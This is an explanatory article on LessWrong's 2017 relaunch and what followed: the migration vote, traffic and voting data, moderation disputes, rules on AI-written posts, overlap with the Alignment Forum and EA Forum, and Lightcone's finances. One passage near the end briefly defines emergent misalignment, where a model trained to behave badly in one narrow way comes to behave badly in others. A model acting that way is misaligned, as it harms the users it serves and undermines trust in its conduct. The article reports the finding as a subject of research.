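*LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* announced that the new site would open to the public on 20 September 2017, at a temporary address. Users who had at least 1,000 karma when the team announced the vote would then vote on whether to move the site to lesswrong.com. Under the rules in *Leaving beta*, the move would not go ahead if more than half of the votes were against it.

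The vote was 87% in favour. The team began the transfer on 22 March 2018, as the *LW Migration Announcement* set out, and kept old links working.

The result is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it looks, because Habryka had warned that a defeat would probably mean archiving LessWrong, since nobody was going to maintain the old version. One user still preferred the old site but saw no point in keeping it because it was dead. Another wanted to move later, once the team had fixed the "seriously bad" comment editor, but found that *Leaving beta* did not offer that choice. The team's policy was to switch as soon as the new site had the old one's core features and improve it afterwards.

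### How much the post caused

People wanted to rebuild LessWrong before Salamon wrote her post. One commenter on it estimated that it was at least the tenth thread on how to fix the site. Vaniver had published a post called "LessWrong 2.0" in 2015, and one of the people planning the 2016 survey was already working on a project of that name. *Less Wrong 2016 Strategy Proposal*, by Deku-shrub and Elo, set out a direction for the site that included blogs, a wiki, local meetups and two chat services. That is nearly the opposite of a single locus, which suggests that people could want a revival without accepting Salamon's reason for one.

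Habryka wrote in his plan that what he valued in the old site had also motivated him to make LessWrong 2.0 happen. People without credentials could contribute, they often gave their true reasons for a belief, and they could write at whatever length a subject needed. He then introduced Salamon's argument as a broader point that was also very important to him.

Years later he recalled that the project began on a long walk one New Year's Eve, apparently in 2016. He told Vaniver that he might revive LessWrong, and learned only then that Vaniver was its benevolent dictator. He asked for permission and got it. If he remembered correctly, he had not followed the thread under Salamon's post very closely, because Vaniver's nomination was one of the first things in it. But he also remembered Vaniver having no plans for the site, which is hard to reconcile with the new organisation and codebase that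 Vaniver announced within three weeks.

Even in Habryka's account, the thread mattered, because Salamon's nomination in the comments gave Vaniver the authority to say yes when Habryka asked him. Earlier revivals had lacked anyone with that authority. The thread also contained early versions of some of the new features. The user SatvikBeri had proposed giving more weight to votes from highly rated users, and another commenter had described the Sunshine Regiment by name.

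Salamon's post therefore probably did more by settling who was in charge than by persuading people to write. This might have been settled without her, since Vaniver already had the technical powers and had been thinking about the site for a year. But he had held those powers for some time without replacing the software, and the plan to replace it came less than two months after she put his name forward.

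## What happened to the discussion afterwards

People came back to LessWrong after the relaunch, and its staff say 2025 was the site's biggest year yet for traffic. But traffic doesn't show whether people can assume that others have read the same things, get answers to their criticism and build on earlier arguments, as Salamon wanted.

### Visits, users and votes

Issa Rice's *LessWrong analytics February 2009 to January 2017* reported Google Analytics data for nearly the whole life of the old site. The site had 52.2 million page views over 19.7 million visits, or about 6.6 million page views a year. Traffic had been falling since early 2012, before Yudkowsky and Alexander turned to other projects and before users began discussing the vote harassment. It rose after Salamon's post, but Rice called the rise small compared with the long decline. One reader noticed that page views still seemed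 to be above their 2010 level even though commenting had dropped below its own, which would suggest that people kept reading the site after much of the conversation had stopped.

In *Data analysis of LW* (2019), Ruben Bloom, who did analytics for the new team, counted the logged-in users who posted, commented, voted or viewed something each month. About three-quarters as many people were posting as on the old site, and the median post was twice as long, at roughly 1,000 words. More newcomers were voting and reading each month than at any time before the relaunch, though some of them were probably old users with new accounts.

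Commenting remained far below its old level. The median user visited on two or three days a month, down from four or five up to 2014. Bloom suspected that people had once used LessWrong for some of what they now did on Facebook. The loss of comments would have mattered little to Salamon if they were mostly small talk, but a count of commenters doesn't distinguish small talk from objections.

In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Nuño Sempere looked for committed newcomers to LessWrong and found 14 people who had joined since the start of 2019 and earned more than 500 karma. Only about three of them belonged to organisations aligned with effective altruism, so the site was doing more than republishing the work of existing institutes. He concluded that the community had recovered from its decline.

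Sempere also tried to convert votes into research. He assumed that 100 votes on posts were worth two weeks of a researcher's time, which made the 40,000 votes of 2020 worth about 17 years of work, from a site with around six staff. He offered this as a rough approximation. It depends heavily on audience size, since twice as many people voting on the same posts would have doubled the estimate without any more research.

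The LessWrong team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021 and now also runs Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone reported 4.2 million users and 22 million page views for the year. It said users had grown by almost 100% since 2024 and views by about 65%, but added in a footnote that AI agents browsing the web had probably made the increase look twice as large as it was. The appeal also reprints the previous year's rough estimate of 3 million users and 20 million views, which would make the growth 40% and 10%. Readership probably grew, but these numbers don't show by how much.

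### What the counts can't settle

Even an accurate traffic count is a poor guide to intellectual progress. In the comments on Bloom's analysis, Habryka explained why the site kept its view counter private. The most viewed posts were mostly not the ones he thought were good, and in some subjects they were predictably worse. He feared that a public counter would tempt writers towards clickbait and community drama.

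It is also hard to tell how much the new site contributed to the recovery, because there is no LessWrong that stayed on the old software to compare it with. The team had asked Yudkowsky to publish his book *Inadequate Equilibria* on the new site to attract readers at the start, so even the jump in activity in autumn 2017 has at least two causes. Public interest in AI then grew enormously, and a site known for discussing AI risk would probably have gained readers anyway.

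The EA Forum is the closest comparison, since it runs on LessWrong's code and has many of the same readers. According to a summary of *EA EDA looking at forum trends across 2023*, posts and comments there fell during 2023, and comments dropped rapidly after the scandal at FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism. The scandal means the decline isn't a fair test of the software, but it is still some evidence that LessWrong's recovery wasn't due to its code alone.

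Sempere thought a key question was whether people would have written many of the posts elsewhere. One critic of Lightcone thinks they very likely would have, and that LessWrong has drawn writing away from established blogs and from new ones people would have started on Substack, a newsletter platform, where more outsiders would have seen it.

In a 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, about 350 people it considered promising answered questions about what had influenced their careers. Roughly 40 put LessWrong, not counting Yudkowsky's writing, among their top four influences, and about 125 named 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Eli Rose, who worked on grants to Lightcone, considered this good evidence that the site mattered. He also noted that the survey reached people who had been helped and would miss most of the harm, and that its results did not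 rule out that the same discussions would have gone better on another platform.

### Shared reading

LessWrong published 748 posts in November 2025, or about 25 a day. Of these, 212 came from Inkhaven, a residency where 41 people paid to spend the month at Lighthaven and publish something every day. The Inkhaven posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 28 for the rest, so the extra posts weren't filler. But few people with jobs can read 25 posts a day, so a writer can't assume anyone has read a particular one.

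Habryka reads the site for about two hours a day, and even he felt that the list of recent comments no longer showed him what he wanted to see. His team responded with a front-page feed designed to show each reader new and archived posts they would like. The feed may improve what each person reads, but it may also make it harder for writers to guess what their readers have read, a drawback of personal feeds that came up in Salamon's thread.

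Two other features work in the opposite direction. Moderators still "curate" posts, picking them out for everyone's attention, and users vote in an annual review on which posts from an earlier year have held up. Benito writes in *Benito's Shortform Feed* that an author's profile now shows in gold the posts that moderators curated or that passed the review. A delayed vote suits a canon better than a weekly one, because by then the first excitement has passed and some of the errors have come to light. But a writer can learn from the colour only that a post is well regarded, and still has to guess whether the audience has read it.

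The Sequences probably have less influence than they once did, too. One user argued in 2026 that many current members have absorbed the site's norms without reading the original essays, and that almost nobody reads the old comments. Another replied that norms can't convey a technical argument, such as one about quantum mechanics, and that people need the original text for that. Joseph Miller, who had worked on AI alignment for more than two years, thought LessWrong had become a de facto journal for AI safety, and that many people now post there without much interest in its canon as a result. These are impressions, and AI safety researchers may well share a newer reading list of their own. Still, it is doubtful that five people at a gathering today would all have read the same main posts.

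### Answering critics

In 2018 the team considered how much criticism an author should have to put up with. Raymond Arnold's *Meta-tations on Moderation* (Raemon, 2018) proposed a "Public Archipelago" in which authors would set the norms for discussion under their own posts and could remove comments that broke them. His premise, very like Salamon's, was that discussion was happening in private by default, so people had to work their way into the right social circles to keep up. He thought writers struggled to build more advanced ideas because they couldn't rely on everyone knowing the intermediate ones.

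Arnold accepted that giving authors control over comments would discourage some criticism. But he thought that forcing authors to host a fully public argument under every post discouraged them from writing, and did more harm than people realised. Critics could still reply in a separate post. He argued that even a strictly moderated public post might be better than a Facebook conversation that outsiders never saw.

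One reader worried that authors would hide comments they disagreed with. John Maxwell preferred a referee who wasn't part of the argument. Said Achmiz, a frequent critic on the site, welcomed a planned public log of deletions but doubted that the conversations Arnold hoped to bring in were worth having. He had read rationalists' discussions on Facebook and found them so weak that he sometimes lost respect for the people involved.

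Letting critics reply in separate posts protects their freedom to object better than it protects the shared conversation Salamon wanted. A comment sits under the post it criticises, where later readers are likely to find it. With a separate reply, a reader has to come across two posts, which in Salamon's terms raises the power of p, and the original author is under less pressure to respond.

The same conflict came up again in 2025, after a dispute involving Achmiz. In *sunwillrise's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in 2025, sunwillrise agreed with Achmiz that the site's standards of reasoning were low and that comment sections without regular criticism turn into mutual praise. But sunwillrise also suspected that Achmiz had helped drive good writers away, and thought the comments no longer produced the long, surprising exchanges they once had.

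Gwern, a prolific essayist who used to write often on LessWrong, said that Achmiz's replies hadn't kept him away, since they argued only in a chat channel. If anything, Achmiz had probably reduced his posting indirectly, by helping to build gwern's own website. Gwern thought that the ability to ban one particular user from his posts on the old site would have made only a slight difference. His case counts against Arnold's hope that more control would bring authors back, but it is only one case, and gwern was unusually attached to his own website.

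### Posts that nobody wrote

AI-generated text creates a new difficulty for critics, because the person named as its author may not be able to defend it. During 2025 the amount of new material submitted to LessWrong more than tripled, and much of it broke the site's rules on AI writing. In those rules, the site asked authors to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. The 2025 policy also let people put AI text in a labelled section that readers could skip.

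The moderators of LessWrong tightened the policy on AI writing in early 2026. Text that a language model wrote or substantially revised must now go in a block labelled with the model's name, and software automatically rejects posts that look too much like unlabelled AI writing. The moderators had enforced the old rules fairly consistently on newcomers but very inconsistently on established users, and the new check applies to both. They explained that readers want to know what a person thinks. A reader who asks why an author is so confident about a claim isn't helped by hearing that the author didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, isn't confident.

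That explanation fits Salamon's idea of a conversation well, since nobody can press an author for an answer the author never had. But the rule may also discourage posts that it allows. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, dictates rough drafts and has a model turn them into prose, which he then edits. He read the policy as covering several of his most popular posts, and said he would have broken it or moved them to a personal blog. The moderators answered that his posts were fine and that their detector had scored all four he listed at zero. A less well-known author might not have asked whether the policy applied to them.

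Under a policy adopted in July, the EA Forum (2026) uses software to label posts according to their score on Pangram, a program that detects AI text. Its earlier system, in which authors wrote their own disclosures, had failed. Some people added disclosures they didn't need, while others posted low-effort AI text with a statement that they had edited it heavily and stood by it.

### Building on earlier work

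The new site's best evidence is for later work building on earlier work, and most of it comes from AI alignment. Lightcone says that in 2017 an outsider needed more than 200 hours to understand the field from public material, if it was possible at all, because a few researchers shared the core ideas in conversation. By 2020, it says, 20 to 30 hours with the best posts was enough. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote that year that the Alignment Forum, a companion site for AI alignment research, had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". These are estimates from people close to the project, and Shah's score is still low, but they suggest that newcomers could more easily learn the ideas they needed to build on.

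One donor to Lightcone had watched David Bau, a professor who studies the internal workings of AI models, bring up a LessWrong post on his screen and talk students through it. The post, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, is the source of the "logit lens", a technique for seeing what a language model would predict partway through its computation. Bau sometimes uses the technique to introduce students to the subject. Another donor, who had studied philosophy in graduate school, found that an academic paper took ten times as long to write as a post and then years to publish, whereas LessWrong readers responded quickly.

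Bau's students can use the logit lens by following a link to one post, without having read the rest of LessWrong. Hoffman thought academics similarly build on sources that their readers may not know. Salamon still posts on LessWrong, and she recently wrote up a basic concept there so that she could link to it. This doesn't abandon her 2016 argument, but it is a way of using the site that doesn't depend on everyone having read the same posts. A lot of traffic also goes to posts more than a year old, so the archive serves at least part of the purpose Hoffman had in mind for a searchable archive.

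Sunwillrise, by contrast, complained that newer discussions seldom led to different models of a problem. People can cite an old post without continuing its argument. Lightcone itself wrote that it had little new evidence of intellectual progress from 2025, and that anybody unconvinced by the previous decade of ideas was unlikely to change their mind.

### One forum or several

Every post on the Alignment Forum is also a LessWrong post, and the team intends most of the discussion to happen on LessWrong. The Forum gives researchers a page they can link to professionally without having to explain the odd subjects discussed around it. Its membership standards are less clear, and Miller didn't know how to get permission to post there, although he expected the relevant people to see anything he put on LessWrong.

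These two sites therefore work as one collection of posts with two entrances. The EA Forum is separate, with its own moderators and rules. Authors can publish the same post there and on LessWrong, but each copy gathers its own comments, so someone who reads one copy can easily miss a good objection under the other. Cross-posting raises the chance that people have read a post, but not that they have read the criticism of it. Relations between the sites are also not always close. Habryka wrote the software the EA Forum is based on, but he has stopped posting there and recommends that others do the same.

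LessWrong and its companion site come fairly close to a single locus for public discussion of AI alignment. Rose called them the main place on the public internet for in-depth discussion of AI safety research agendas. The wider community's discussion is less centralised. In 2016 someone proposed a small core with topical centres, but nearly the reverse has happened, because the centre for alignment has a firm boundary while the general site, which would have to be the core, publishes more than anyone can follow.

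Many established writers publish elsewhere. Sunwillrise listed ten who had left LessWrong or now wrote there much less, including Yudkowsky, Alexander and gwern. Yudkowsky had moved to Twitter, now X, by way of several other places, and Alexander writes on Substack. Gwern prefers his own website because he can design a page around a particular essay and keep all his work together. In 2020 he also set up a Reddit forum for papers on scaling up AI models, partly to avoid flooding LessWrong with them.

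Ben Pace, a LessWrong staff member, warned against reading too much into the list, since most people don't keep blogging for ten years on any site. Gwern agreed that departures were normal and was more troubled by the lack of replacements. He saw few good new writers anywhere online and wondered whether chat services such as Discord were partly to blame. In his experience, conversations there scroll away and are hard to find again, and nothing leads people from short messages to longer work. Habryka had made much the same complaint about Facebook in 2017.

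Private discussion also has attractions. One alignment researcher credited some quick changes of mind to exchanges in shared Google documents, and thought people in public comment sections worked hard to avoid looking wrong. Much of the research now also starts outside LessWrong. In 2025 LessWrong users spent a good deal of time on emergent misalignment, which AI companies and others had already published on. This is the finding that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in others. Lightcone helped to present *AI 2027*, a forecast of how advanced AI might arrive, but the forecast has its own website, which drew about 5 million users in 2025, more than LessWrong did.

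AI also takes up much more of the discussion than it used to. Gwern thought readers of the old LessWrong would have loved his essays on cat psychology, but he saw no point in submitting them now. Bloom replied that the team had tried to keep the range of topics wide but that many people had come for AI. Salamon might count the focus on AI as success, though breadth of topics was one of her reasons for choosing LessWrong.

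### Depending on Habryka

Nobody was clearly in charge of LessWrong in 2016, but Habryka now is, and the site depends on him. A commenter wrote in 2026 that it "runs at Bus Factor Habryka". A project's bus factor is the number of people it could not survive losing. The commenter thought this dependence was probably fine, reasoning that George Washington had to leave behind a government that would work without him, but LessWrong only needs to last until advanced AI arrives if that happens within 20 years, as it may.

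Habryka took the risk seriously when he relaunched the site. Writers had told him they didn't want to put effort into a site they expected to decline, so he promised its main contributors that he would keep it healthy for five years, a period that has now ended. Bloom later ran the site from day to day for about a year and a half while Habryka worked on other projects, so the staff have managed without his constant attention.

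Running out of money is the more immediate danger. Habryka wrote in December 2025 that Lightcone would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million for the following year. He said he would make sure the posts ended up somewhere suitable, but didn't expect to keep the site going long-term on a much smaller budget. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* lists $1,457,155 in donations, about $57,000 above that minimum, towards a goal of $2 million.
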